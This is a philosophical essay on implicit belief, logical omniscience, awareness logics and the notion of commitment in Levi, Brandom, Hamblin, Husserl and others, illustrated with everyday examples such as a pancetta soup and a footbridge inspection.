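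Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could bring its queen out early without having stored that goal. The program might consider its pieces in order, from least to most valuable, and move the first one for which it finds an acceptable move. Its programmer would expect this to keep the queen back. But suppose the programmer designed the scoring of moves for the later stages of the game and favoured aggressive ones. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the moves of the lesser pieces and reaches the queen much too soon. Alternatively, the program might be poor at controlling the centre of the board, so that good opponents regularly force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins suggests, the goal of getting the queen out really belongs to the opponent.

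Even if the program contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", Cummins would deny that the machine running it believed it should do so. The machine would merely execute the instruction, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". By contrast, the machine represents the positions of the pieces, can use them as premises in working out a move, and may be able to correct them. Cummins treats these as the main necessary conditions for belief, and the instruction about the queen meets none of them. Similarly, a novice repairing an appliance remembers that it will not start if it is unplugged, and infers that he should check the plug. An expert may just check the plug when an appliance does not start. If the expert's mind only executes this rule and does not represent it, then on Cummins's view the expert has a skill rather than a piece of knowledge.

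Most philosophers would agree that a chess program of this kind does not literally believe anything about its queen. But a person could be built the same way, which is a problem for representationalism. Imagine a club player who brings out her queen early in every game and never says to herself that she should. Her coach tells her, "You think the queen belongs in the middle of the board." His description explains her losses and helps him teach her, and it seems natural to take him literally.

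A representationalist who agrees with the coach accepts that the player has a belief she has neither stored nor could derive from anything stored. Only a pattern in how she plays and would play makes the coach's description true. If such a pattern is enough for belief in her case, it is hard to see why anyone else should also need a representation, and the theory has become dispositionalism or interpretationism. The representationalist can avoid this by rejecting the coach's description, but then has to treat a useful and ordinary way of explaining behaviour as a figure of speech.

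Cummins's conditions allow one to hold the second position and still say that the woman believes there are fewer than nine planets. She can bring that belief to mind, reason from it, and drop it if astronomers find another planet. The chess program can do none of this with "get the queen out early". If the club player can do these things once her coach has spoken, she may have had the belief, or at least a readiness to form it. If she sincerely finds the idea absurd and still moves her queen on the fourth move, her play looks more like habit. This seems the right way to divide the cases, but it gives representationalists no advantage over liberal dispositionalists, who also count a readiness to reason and to respond to evidence as part of believing.

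### Logical omniscience

Logicians also faced the problem of unstored beliefs. In the standard logic of belief, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, a person believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world she has not ruled out. A possible world is a complete way things might be.

Suppose Nadia believes that today is a public holiday, and that if today is a public holiday then the library is shut. Both beliefs are true in every world that she has not ruled out. The library must then be shut in each of those worlds too, so according to this logic she believes that it is shut. The same reasoning works for every inference, however long. Anyone who believed the axioms of geometry would believe all the theorems, and everyone would believe every truth of logic. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

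Philosophers who take the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds have a closely related problem. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 and the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1 would have the same content. Robert Stalnaker, who defends this account of content, replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, though few philosophers have accepted this reply. On his view, someone can believe that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth without believing that "the cosine of 0 is 1" does.

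Nadia has set off for the library with her books. One response is that the logic describes what she is committed to, rather than what she would recognise as her beliefs, a proposal by Isaac Levi that Hill (2012) quotes in *Awareness and equilibrium*. The other is to change the logic so that it allows her to miss the conclusion.

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque 1984) uses separate operators for the two kinds of belief. Implicit belief includes whatever follows from it, so it is closed under consequence, but explicit belief is not. Levesque got this result by replacing complete worlds with situations. A situation can leave a sentence without a truth value, or it can be incoherent and make a sentence both true and false. "If *p* then *q*" amounts to "not *p*, or *q*", so a situation in which *p* is both true and false can make both *p* and the conditional true without making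 *q* true. If Nadia has not ruled out such a situation, she can explicitly believe both premises without explicitly believing the conclusion.

This is an odd account of her mistake. Nadia has failed to put two facts together, but she has not left open the possibility that today both is and is not a holiday. In Levesque's logic, people are also still very good at pure logic. Anyone who explicitly believes "*p* or not *p*" for each of a set of simple sentences also explicitly believes every logical truth built from those sentences, even one that takes a page to write down.

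### Adding an awareness set

Fagin and Halpern (1988), in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, took a different approach, which starts from the thought that people cannot have beliefs about concepts they lack. They kept implicit belief as truth in every world the person considers possible. They then gave each person an "awareness set", which is a list of sentences that can differ from one state of the world to another. A person explicitly believes a sentence if she implicitly believes it and it is in her awareness set. With B for explicit belief, L for implicit belief and A for membership of the set, the definition is

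Bφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ

where φ stands for any sentence and ∧ means "and".

Their logic of general awareness places no restrictions on the set. Suppose Nadia's set contains only *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Since *p* and *q* can each be true or false, there are four kinds of world. Believing *p* rules out the two in which today is not a holiday, and believing the conditional rules out the one in which it is a holiday and the library is open. One kind of world remains, and Nadia implicitly believes everything true in it.

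| Sentence | Implicitly believed | In Nadia's awareness set | Explicitly believed | Explicitly believed if the set contains every sentence built from *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If *p* then *q* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *q* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *p* and *q* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Not *q* | No | No | No | No |

In the fourth column, Nadia explicitly believes both premises but does not explicitly believe that the library is shut, a result that the standard logic could not give.

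The last column comes from a restriction that many later writers have adopted. Logicians call simple sentences such as *p* and *q* "atoms" because they build other sentences from them. The restriction is that a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of all the atoms in it. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, describe such awareness as "generated by primitive propositions". Nadia is aware of "if *p* then *q*", so she must be aware of *q*. Since she already believes *q* implicitly, she now believes it explicitly, and the logic can no longer describe her case, in which she walks to the library.

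The same thing happens with any inference whose conclusion contains only atoms that appear in the premises. If Nadia explicitly believes the premises, she implicitly believes the conclusion and already has every atom in it, so she explicitly believes it too. She is again logically omniscient within her own vocabulary and can miss only consequences that introduce a new atom. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, use the example of a SIMM, a computer memory module of the early 1990s. "Today is a public holiday or the price of SIMMs is falling" follows from *p*, but Nadia will not explicitly believe it if she has never heard of SIMMs.

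A weaker restriction is enough to give Nadia the belief about the library. Fagin and colleagues consider a program that computes whether a sentence is true only after computing whether its parts are. Its awareness set has to contain the parts of every sentence in it, so if it contains "if *p* then *q*", it also contains *q*. In *Awareness*, a survey of these logics, Schipper (2014) doubts that awareness of the atoms should always imply awareness of the sentences built from them. Someone may be able to think about each atom but not about a very complicated sentence that joins them all.

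### What the awareness set can explain

Without restrictions, the set can fit almost any pattern of success and failure. For example, it can contain "*p* or *q*" and leave out "*q* or *p*". That is sometimes realistic, because a program might settle the first half of a sentence quickly and get stuck on the second. Fagin and colleagues illustrate why order matters with the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0.

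They also suggest that being aware of a sentence could mean being able to compute its truth within some time *T*. This is close to Dennett's swift derivability, except that the logician chooses a value for *T*, which makes the boundary precise. The terms differ, however, because the belief that there are fewer than eleven planets would be implicit for Dennett but explicit in this logic if *T* were a few seconds. The logicians use "implicit belief" to cover every consequence of what a person believes, including theorems the person could not derive in a lifetime.

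If awareness means thinking about a sentence or understanding it, the definition has an implausible result even when the set has no restrictions. Once *q* is in the set, Nadia must explicitly believe it. She could not stand on the library steps, wonder whether the library was shut, and fail to make the connection. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) raises a similar objection with an example from elementary geometry, in which whether a student reaches the answer depends on whether she is aware of the mathematical facts she has learned. In the logic it proposes, a person can be aware of something she implicitly knows without explicitly knowing it. The time-limit reading avoids the objection, since *q* stays out of the set until Nadia can work it out, but then the set only lists the conclusions she can reach and does not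 explain why she can reach them.

Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics, the logic of "local reasoning", explains Nadia's mistake more naturally. In this logic a person has several frames of mind, each with its own set of worlds, and she believes a sentence if it is true in every world of at least one frame. In one frame Nadia has ruled out every world in which today is not a holiday, but not every world in which the library is open. In another she is thinking about opening hours, and has ruled out only the worlds in which today is a holiday and the library is open. She believes *p* in the first frame and "if *p* then *q*" in the second, but *q* in neither. If she pooled the two, only worlds in which the library is shut would remain, so she believes *q* implicitly.

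Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's picture of beliefs stored in fragments is very similar. It also shows how far the logicians' implicit belief can be from what we ordinarily call belief. If David Lewis kept his inconsistent opinions about Nassau Street and the railway in separate frames, no world would be compatible with all of them once they were pooled. Every sentence is trivially true in every world of an empty set, so he would have implicitly believed everything, including that there are nine hundred planets.

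### Awareness without consciousness

The awareness operator in these logics records whether a sentence is on a list. It does not model consciousness, and Fagin and colleagues explicitly decline to give the notion a fixed cognitive meaning. Besides the time limit, they mention familiarity with all the propositions in a sentence as a possible interpretation. Economists usually use a narrower idea, and Schipper describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In his example, neither the owner of a firm nor a potential buyer knows whether somebody will sue it. The owner knows that a lawsuit is possible, but the buyer has never thought of one, so only the buyer is unaware. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, similarly defines unawareness as the inability to entertain a proposition.

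People can know that they are unaware of something in this sense. A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of relevant things that she is not, even though she could not name one. Halpern and Rêgo point out that, under the rule about atoms, the doctor cannot explicitly know that she is unaware of a specific fact *q*. She would need the sentence "I am unaware of *q*" in her awareness set, and because that sentence contains *q*, she would then be aware of *q*. Halpern and Rêgo therefore extended the logic so that she can know "There is something I am unaware of", which does not mention any specific fact.

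None of these definitions requires anyone to have an experience. If awareness means familiarity with the atoms, Jones keeps the same awareness set when he falls asleep. A computer program can have an awareness set too, and Fagin and colleagues use programs as examples as readily as they use people.

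## Being committed to what follows from one's beliefs

Nadia is walking to the library because she has not put together her beliefs about the holiday and the library. Logicians who use awareness sets changed the logic of belief to allow for mistakes like hers. The American philosopher Isaac Levi kept the logic but interpreted it as describing what people are committed to believing, which can go far beyond what they have noticed.

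### Three senses of "Jones believes"

*Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi, 1999) considers a man, Jones, who believes that Bill is the father of Joe. This may mean that Jones has a commitment that obliges him to have the dispositions that go with this belief. It may mean that he has some of those dispositions. For example, he would say yes if asked whether Bill was Joe's father, and he would include Joe in a party for all of Bill's children. Or it may mean that he has shown these dispositions, by answering the question or by thinking to himself that Bill is Joe's father.

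Dispositionalists already recognise the dispositions and the events that manifest them. Levi adds the commitment, and his next example shows how it differs from both. Jones learns that Joe is married to Sue. It follows that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, but Jones has not worked this out and has none of the dispositions that go with believing it. Levi says Jones is already committed to it. When Jones works it out, he begins to fulfil a commitment he has had since he heard about the marriage.

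People fail to fulfil such commitments because they forget things, cannot do the calculation or are too upset to think clearly. According to Levi, none of these failures cancels the commitment, just as a borrower who forgets a repayment still owes it. The person is obliged to take steps to do better. Commitments also persist while a person is asleep, for the same reason that debts do.

Levi gives a new meaning to closure under consequence, the feature of the standard logic that led to the problem of logical omniscience. A set of sentences is closed if it contains everything that follows from its members. No closed set could list what Jones would recognise as his beliefs, but Levi uses one to list Jones's commitments, so it doesn't matter that Jones has never thought of Bill as anyone's father-in-law.

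Levi compares the closed set to an equilibrium in economics or thermodynamics. Nobody's beliefs reach perfect equilibrium, and Levi doubts that models of perfectly rational people predict real people's behavior very well. He thinks the models are useful as standards we can use to see where our thinking falls short.

Hill points out that this works only if merely noticing an issue never changes what a person is committed to. He describes an air-traffic controller who told ground control ten minutes ago where a flight was and has not thought about it since. When a colleague mentions the flight to him in the toilets, the controller no longer believes that it is in that position and decides to check. The controller seems to have learned nothing new, yet his commitments seem to have changed.

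Levi could reply that the controller's commitment lapsed as the minutes passed, since he knew all along that aircraft move. Hill also describes a doctor who was once an expert on a disease and believed that a particular drug had a good chance of curing it. He has read nothing about the disease for two years, and when a patient with it arrives, he is no longer confident enough to prescribe the drug. It is hard to say when the doctor's commitment could have lapsed. Hill adds that in virtually all formal models of belief, beliefs do not lapse on their own, so Levi's defenders would have to revise the models they wanted to defend.

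### Acknowledged and consequential commitments

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, made commitments central to his book *Making It Explicit* (1994). Someone who says that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia is committed to Philadelphia's being east of Pittsburgh, though she may never have thought of this and might deny it. Brandom would say that her commitment to the claim about Pittsburgh is acknowledged, because she is prepared to avow it. Her commitment to the claim about Philadelphia is consequential, meaning that it follows by good inference from her other commitments.

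Brandom thinks the word "belief" is ambiguous between what a person would say and what follows from what she says. If her statements imply that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh but she would not say so, she believes it only in the second sense. He proposes to talk about commitments instead, specifying whether the person acknowledges them.

On this proposal, we do not need to decide whether Tomas, the shopkeeper who had never compared his takings with his costs, already believed that he was losing money. He had an acknowledged commitment to each figure and a consequential commitment to the loss. If he told his bank that business was good, he contradicted his own commitments, but he was not lying, because he had not acknowledged the loss. The proposal still relies on dispositions, since being prepared to avow something is itself a disposition.

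Consequential commitments also extend further than implicit beliefs, which people can usually derive quickly. The woman who knows that there are eight planets and knows the rules of arithmetic is committed to there being 40,320 orders in which to list them, even if she never works this out. Her commitment doesn't depend on how long the calculation would take, so the question of where to draw the line, which arises for implicit belief, does not arise for commitment.

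### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a game in which participants keep score on one another. Each keeps track of which claims the others are committed to, and which of those claims they are entitled to, meaning that they have adequate grounds for them.

To update the score, the scorekeeper has to know how claims bear on one another. Some inferences preserve commitment, as in the Pittsburgh and Philadelphia example. Others only pass on entitlement. *Making "Reasons" Explicit* (Laurier, 2009) gives the example of a dry match. Someone entitled to say that a match is dry has a reason to say that it will light if struck, but she need not say so, because it might be extremely cold. Finally, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

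Suppose that Ines has made soup for a party and tells Karl that it is vegetarian. Since she is the cook, Karl takes her to be entitled to this. A little later he asks what makes it taste so good, and she says that there is pancetta in it. Karl then updates her score:

1. He adds the claim she has just made, that there is pancetta in the soup, to her commitments.
2. He adds the consequences of that claim. Pancetta is meat, so she is now committed to there being meat in the soup, although she has not said so.
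3. He looks for incompatible claims. A soup with meat in it is not vegetarian, so he removes her entitlement to say that it is. She is still committed to its being vegetarian, because she has not taken that back.
4. He assesses whether she is entitled to her new claim. She put the pancetta in herself, so he decides that she is. She is therefore also entitled to say that there is meat in the soup, and has a reason to say that it is salty, though she is not committed to that. Karl can now repeat what she said about the pancetta and refer anyone who doubts it to her.

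"So there's meat in it," says Karl. "I never said there was meat in it," says Ines. "It's only pancetta, for the flavour." Ines is trying to disavow a commitment. Karl crosses the claim about meat off the list and works out what follows from the claims that remain. She still says that there is pancetta in the soup, and pancetta is meat, so he has to put the claim about meat back. To remove it, she would have to withdraw the claim about pancetta, perhaps by admitting that she had left it in the fridge.

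| Claim | Before Ines mentions pancetta | After she mentions it | After her disavowal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is vegetarian. | Committed and entitled | Committed, not entitled | Committed, not entitled |
| There is pancetta in the soup. | Neither | Committed and entitled | Committed and entitled |
| There is meat in the soup. | Neither | Committed and entitled | Committed and entitled, but disowned |
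| The soup is salty. | Neither | Entitled, not committed | Entitled, not committed |

Karl has been more lenient than Brandom's definition of incompatibility seems to allow. Ines is still committed to the soup's being vegetarian, and on a literal reading of the definition, this commitment rules out entitlement to the claim about pancetta as well, so she would be entitled to neither claim. Laurier argues that Brandom cannot intend this, and that a commitment should defeat a rival claim only if the speaker is entitled to the commitment. Karl scored Ines this way, and it is surely the better rule. Otherwise anyone could lose the right to say what she has seen by also saying something careless.

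### Whose assumptions count

Karl relied on the assumption that pancetta is meat, which Ines presumably shares. Suppose instead that she had said only that she used the stock in the blue tub. She thinks the tub contains vegetable stock, but Karl filled it himself and knows it contains chicken stock. If he works out the consequences of what she said from her assumptions, she is committed to the soup containing vegetable stock, but if he uses his own, she is committed to it containing chicken stock.

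Brandom thinks that scorekeepers need to do both, and that there is no official score apart from the ones people keep. Karl has to use Ines's assumptions to predict that she will offer a bowl to Rohan, a vegetarian guest, and his own to decide whether Rohan should eat it. We can report both scores. Karl could say that Ines believes the soup contains vegetable stock, or he could say of the chicken stock that she believes it is suitable for vegetarians.

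On Levi's account, a person's commitments depend only on that person's own beliefs. Jones becomes committed to Bill's being Sue's father-in-law when he hears about the marriage. A wedding guest who judged Jones's commitments using the guest's own knowledge would have counted him as committed from the day of the wedding. This second kind of commitment helps us find out whether Jones is right, but it is a poor candidate for a belief of his, since he may never have heard of Sue. Levi's narrower version is more plausible as an account of standing belief.

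People may also disagree about which inferences are good. Williams, in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, imagines Ada trying to convince Beth that there are irrational numbers *x* and *y* for which *x* to the power *y* is rational. Ada considers √2 to the power √2. If it is rational, then *x* and *y* can both be √2. If it is irrational, let *x* be that number and *y* be √2, since

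(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2^2 = 2

and 2 is rational. Beth accepts what Ada says about each case. But she favours intuitionistic logic, which does not let her assume, without proof, that a number is either rational or not. She therefore denies that she is committed to the conclusion. Ada replies that classical logic is correct and that Beth is committed whether she likes it or not.

Williams calls Ada's conception of commitment externalist and Beth's internalist, and holds that the internalist one matters for rationality. It does seem unfair to call Beth irrational for following rules she has thought about carefully. But on the internalist conception, a gambler who accepts the rule that black is due after a run of reds would be committed to black being due, and could fault the rest of us for missing this only by his own standards. We would still want to say that he is reasoning badly,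 so we also need a standard that does not depend on what he accepts.

### Inconsistent commitments

Ines is committed to there being meat in the soup. She is also committed to there being none, because she has not withdrawn her claim that the soup is vegetarian. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If there is meat in the soup, then either there is meat in the soup or the moon is made of green cheese. But there is no meat in the soup. Therefore the moon is made of green cheese, and Ines is committed to that too.

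Ines could easily find her mistake, but some contradictions are much harder to find. Williams supposes that Ada believes the axioms of arithmetic but, because somebody misinformed her, also believes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Williams takes the theorem to follow from the axioms by rules that Ada accepts, so her beliefs are inconsistent, though she would have to follow a very long proof to discover this. Most of us probably have hidden inconsistencies of this sort. If they commit us all to everything, we learn nothing about a person from what she is committed to.

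Levi's theory does not avoid this result. If someone's full beliefs are inconsistent, it leaves her no permissible way to judge how probable anything is. That may be reasonable for a person who has found a contradiction and has to decide what to give up, but it is harsh on Ada, who can still judge whether it is likely to rain.

Another option is to keep score with a weaker logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. But then Karl would have to reject one of the two steps in the argument about the moon, and both are useful. For example, if Ines says that the ladle is in the drawer or the sink, and then that it is not in the drawer, she is surely committed to its being in the sink.

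Williams keeps the logic but divides a person's beliefs into fragments of the mind. On this view, people "co-believe" the beliefs they hold together in one fragment, and they are committed only to what follows from beliefs in the same fragment. Someone with inconsistent beliefs is therefore not committed to everything, as long as each fragment is consistent. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also divide the mind into fragments, but Williams argues that we need fragments to explain what people do, whatever we think about how minds store beliefs.

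In Williams's example, Harry and Sally both believe that a patio is square, that one side is 8 metres long and another 7, and that its area is 49 square metres. Harry buys 28 metres of fencing and Sally buys 30. Their beliefs are the same, so a list of them cannot explain the difference. It can be explained if Harry combined the shape with the shorter side (4 × 7 = 28) and Sally combined the two lengths (2 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 30).

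This is a good reply, but it gives up part of what made commitment attractive. If Nadia's beliefs about the holiday and the library are in different fragments, she is not yet committed to believing that the library is shut. Williams would say that she ought to combine the two beliefs, since they are compatible, and that she would be committed if she did. That explains what is wrong with her thinking, but it does not preserve Levi's claim that someone who works out a consequence is fulfilling a commitment she already had.

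### Trivial consequences

Gilbert Harman objected to the idea that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, quote his principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". If Ines believes that there is pancetta in the soup, it follows that there is pancetta in the soup or in the bath, that there is pancetta in the soup or in the bath or on the roof, and so on. She would be wasting her time trying to believe all of these.

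Harman also argued that logic does not tell people how to change their minds. Modus ponens, the principle that *q* follows from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", has no exceptions. But Harman (1984) points out that the corresponding rule of inference does, because sometimes we should give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. In another of Williams's examples, Beth believes that the murderer was in the toolshed at midnight, was a member of staff and was over six feet tall. She also believes that the butler is the only member of staff that tall. Ada tells her that she is committed to the butler's being the murderer. Beth can accept this, but she can also decide that somebody mismeasured the gardener's assistant.

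Both points are correct, and they would be decisive if a commitment were an instruction to form a belief. But Levi requires only that a person fulfil a commitment when someone asks her to, and that she look for ways to improve if she cannot. A bank owes money to all its depositors and has to pay any who ask, but it does not have to keep all the money in the till. Similarly, Ines can be committed to every trivial consequence of her claim without storing any of them. Harman's own view allows this, since he thinks that implicit beliefs do not clutter the mind. Beth can also end her commitment by giving up a premise.

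Logic still sets a standard for Beth, in a sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Gottlob Frege thought that the laws of logic "prescribe universally how one should think if one is to think at all". Philosophers now look for "bridge principles" that would link logical consequence to what people ought to think. One modest candidate is that nobody should accept the premises of a valid argument while rejecting its conclusion. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that both sides of the debate have failed to distinguish different kinds of norm, of which directives to the thinker are only one. A teacher can mark down an essay for missing an important consequence without thinking that the student should have written out every consequence.

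This reply is hardest to defend for commitments that nobody could fulfil on request. Levi would say that someone who cannot derive a difficult theorem should try to get better at proofs. But Harman thought that people should form new beliefs only about things that interest them, and it is not clear why a baker with no interest in geometry should practise proofs. Levi's obligation to improve is more plausible if it applies only where the consequence matters to something the person is doing.

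### The preface paradox

In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it is sure to contain errors. She has checked each claim carefully, but she knows that long books nearly always contain errors. Together, her claims imply that the book contains none. If she is committed to what follows from her beliefs, she is committed to the book being free of errors, which she believes is false. Her beliefs are inconsistent, yet she seems more reasonable than an author who thought her book was perfect.

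Probability explains why her modesty is reasonable. If the book makes 300 claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

Levi can reply with his account of full belief, on which a person fully believes something only if she treats it as settled and sees no serious possibility that it is false. A probability of 1 is not enough. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the game will end with probability 1, but it might go on for ever. An author who expects mistakes does not fully believe every claim in her book. She judges each claim very probable, and can consistently judge it very improbable that all of them are true. Levi's closure principle covers only her full beliefs, so it does not commit her to believing that the book is free of mistakes.

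The reply works, but it leaves people with fewer full beliefs than we might expect. Jones presumably knows that people are sometimes wrong about who somebody's father is. If he regards this as a serious possibility in Bill's case, he does not fully believe that Bill is Joe's father, and we can no longer derive his commitment about Sue. Levi could say that Jones treats the matter as settled when planning a party, and that our author treats a date as settled when writing a chapter and reopens such questions when writing the preface. But then her commitments change with what she is doing, although she has learned nothing new.

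A scorekeeper might prefer to say that the author is committed to the claim that her book contains no mistakes but is not entitled to it. Readers do seem to treat authors this way. They hold her responsible for every claim in the book and would not let her defend a wrong date by pointing to the preface. Yet they would not criticise her for refusing to say that the whole book is correct.

Laurier takes inferences that preserve commitment to preserve full entitlement too, so an author who is entitled to each claim in the book should be entitled to all of them together. To avoid this result, the scorekeeper has to allow entitlement to weaken as the number of premises grows. This fits how evidence works. We cannot expect better support for a conclusion than we had for its premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic* observe, but we may well have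 worse. Jones loses very little over two premises, since 0.99 × 0.99 is still about 98 per cent, but the ideal of closure goes wrong in long arguments from uncertain premises.

### Whether a commitment is an obligation

Brandom wrote that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. Laurier argues that this cannot be right. If people are obliged to do something, they are permitted to do it. But Ines is committed to the soup's being vegetarian without being entitled to it.

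Brandom also suggested that being committed to do something could mean not being entitled to refrain from it. Suppose Karl has promised to meet a friend at the station at six and has promised his daughter he will stay at home all evening. By this definition, he is entitled neither to stay at home, because of his promise to his friend, nor to go, because of his promise to his daughter. But Laurier points out that Brandom allows that someone with incompatible commitments may still be entitled to one of them.

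Laurier also questions whether any norm connects one commitment with another. Someone who is committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue. She cannot fail to have the second commitment once she has the first, but people can break norms. She can, however, acknowledge that the sky is red and refuse to acknowledge that it is not blue, which would be irrational. Laurier concludes that the relevant norms hold between acts of acknowledging commitments, and that it is hard to see what the commitments themselves contribute.

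A defender of Brandom could compare commitments to debts instead of obligations. Brandom himself avoided traditional terms such as "obligation" because he thought they suggested orders from a superior. Someone can owe more than she can pay, and can owe two people the same car. A debt is not itself an action she ought to perform, but it creates an obligation to pay when the creditor asks. Levi describes commitments to beliefs in much the same way. Debts also add up automatically. A person who owes £10 and £5 can fail to pay, but she cannot break the rule that she owes £15.

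We need the notion of commitment to describe Beth's position when Ada spoke, though Laurier might answer that acts of acknowledging are still enough. Beth was still defending the butler and had not put together her beliefs about the murderer. Ada gave her no new evidence, but showed her something about the position she was already in. This doesn't settle whether commitment is as basic as Brandom thinks. He wants to use commitments to explain how thoughts and sentences have content, and if Laurier is right that the norms govern acts of acknowledging, Brandom also has to explain what gives those acts their content.

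## Commitments made by earlier acts, in persons and in groups

Ines told Karl that the soup was vegetarian, and so committed herself to that claim. Even if she has forgotten the conversation by next week, Karl can still hold her to what she said. Many commitments begin like this, with a statement, judgement or decision that takes seconds, and it is not obvious how such an act can bind someone who no longer has it in mind.

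Suppose Leila, an engineer, inspects a village footbridge in March. She concludes that it is sound, tells the parish council at its next meeting, and turns to other work.

### Convictions that outlast the act

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it. In his *Cartesian Meditations*, based on lectures he gave in Paris in 1929, he wrote that when someone first judges that something is so, the act of judging passes, but she remains a person who holds that opinion, even while she sleeps or thinks about other things. Until she gives the conviction up, she can return to it and find that it is still hers.

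Husserl distinguished still holding a conviction from remembering the act of forming it. If Leila changed her mind, she could still remember every detail of the inspection, but she would no longer hold the conviction. He thought decisions last in the same way, even after the person has carried them out. If Leila decides to close a dangerous bridge and does so, she still stands by what she did unless she repudiates it. In Husserl's view, repudiating it would change her, because decisions and convictions are lasting properties of the person.

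Husserl, like Price, did not think that a lasting opinion required a continuous series of experiences. Price compared belief to the elasticity of a rubber band. Leila's opinion about the bridge differs from elasticity because she formed it by making up her own mind, and she can change her mind.

Husserl's account is less convincing about how convictions end. He admitted that convictions are only relatively lasting, but his examples of how they change, such as cancelling or negating them, are things a person does. Some convictions seem to fade without any such act. Hill's doctor, who had read nothing about a disease for two years, lost his confidence in a drug without ever revoking his opinion of it.

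### Keeping the record in public

Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, developed a public counterpart to these lasting convictions in his book *Fallacies* (1970). He studied what he called dialectical systems, and *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of one as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Two people take turns speaking under fixed rules, and each has a "commitment store", a list of statements that grows and shrinks as they talk.

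In one of Hamblin's systems, a statement goes into the speaker's commitment store. It also goes into the hearer's, unless the hearer's next move is to deny it, question it or say "no commitment". So when Leila tells Owen that the bridge is sound, he becomes committed to this too unless he responds in one of those ways.

Suppose Owen asks why instead. His own commitment is suspended, and Leila has to deny the claim, withdraw it or give a reason. She says that the beams are dry, and that if they are dry, the bridge is sound. Both statements go into her store, and if Owen accepts them, he also becomes committed to the claim that the bridge is sound.

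A month later Leila mentions that the beams are not dry. Her store now contains a statement and its negation, and Owen can demand that she resolve the conflict. She must then say "no commitment" to one of the two, which removes it from her store.

Hamblin's stores are more limited than Brandom's scores. A scorekeeper adds the consequences of what a speaker says, whereas a store contains only some initial axioms of logic and what the moves of the dialogue have put there. Hamblin also made withdrawal very easy. If Leila said "no commitment" to each of her claims as soon as Owen tried to build on it, he could never finish an argument, so some later systems restrict when a speaker may retract.

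The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton asks whether commitment in dialogue is a state of mind or something that others infer from how a person speaks and acts. Hamblin treated commitment as public, so a lobbyist who believed nothing she said would have the same commitment store as a sincere colleague who made the same moves. The store therefore cannot explain how believing something commits a person to it.

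### The commitment in believing

The word "commitment" has several uses even when it applies to one person. Schaab (2019) distinguishes between commitments that follow from a person's attitudes, commitments she makes by promising, and the dedication of someone committed to a career in philosophy. Philosophers have used more than one of these as a model for belief.

Shpall's *Wide and narrow scope* (2011) discusses rational commitments, which people have because of their existing attitudes. His example is Adam, who believes that everything in the Bible is true and that, according to the Bible, God made the world in six days. Adam is therefore committed to believing that God did so. Shpall regards this commitment as a normative relation between the beliefs Adam has and one that he may lack. Ralph Wedgwood similarly holds that when two beliefs commit someone to a third, it is irrational to hold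 the two without the third.

Shpall denies that rationality always requires people to do what they are committed to. A visitor to the Prado might believe, on terrible evidence, that he ought to spit on Velázquez's *Las Meninas*. Rationality does not require him to intend to spit, because he would do much better to give up the belief. But as long as he has the belief, he is committed to the intention, and Shpall thinks there would be something rational about forming it. To support this, Shpall compares two men who accept the same badly supported moral theory. John forms intentions in line with it, while Jim never does. John seems more rational than Jim, though neither should have accepted the theory.

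On this account, a commitment counts in favour of an attitude more strongly than an ordinary reason does, but not decisively. Shpall finds dim sum delicious, which gives him a reason to intend to eat it tomorrow, but he does nothing wrong if he does not intend to. If his moral theory committed him to giving money to Doctors Without Borders, however, his friends could fairly criticise him for not intending to give it.

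Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, starts from the questions that other people can ask a believer. If Leila believes that the bridge is sound, they can rightly ask for her reasons, as distinct from what caused her to believe it. The question makes sense even if she has no reasons. Hieronymi borrows a comparison from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out that asking how much money someone has in her pocket makes sense even if the answer is "none". Presumably it would not make sense only if the person had no pocket. Similarly, it makes sense to ask Leila for her reasons as long as she has settled for herself whether the bridge is sound.

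Hieronymi uses "settling a question" to mean believing an answer to it, not a separate mental event that comes before the belief. Leila has settled whether the bridge is sound simply by believing that it is. She may therefore be answerable for a belief even if she can't remember forming it, and in some contexts "There is a reason, but I can't remember it" is an adequate answer.

Hieronymi also denies that beliefs are voluntary. Leila cannot decide to believe that the bridge is sound in order to be paid by the council. But Hieronymi thinks we are responsible for our beliefs for the same reason we cannot adopt them at will, which is that they express our view of what is true.

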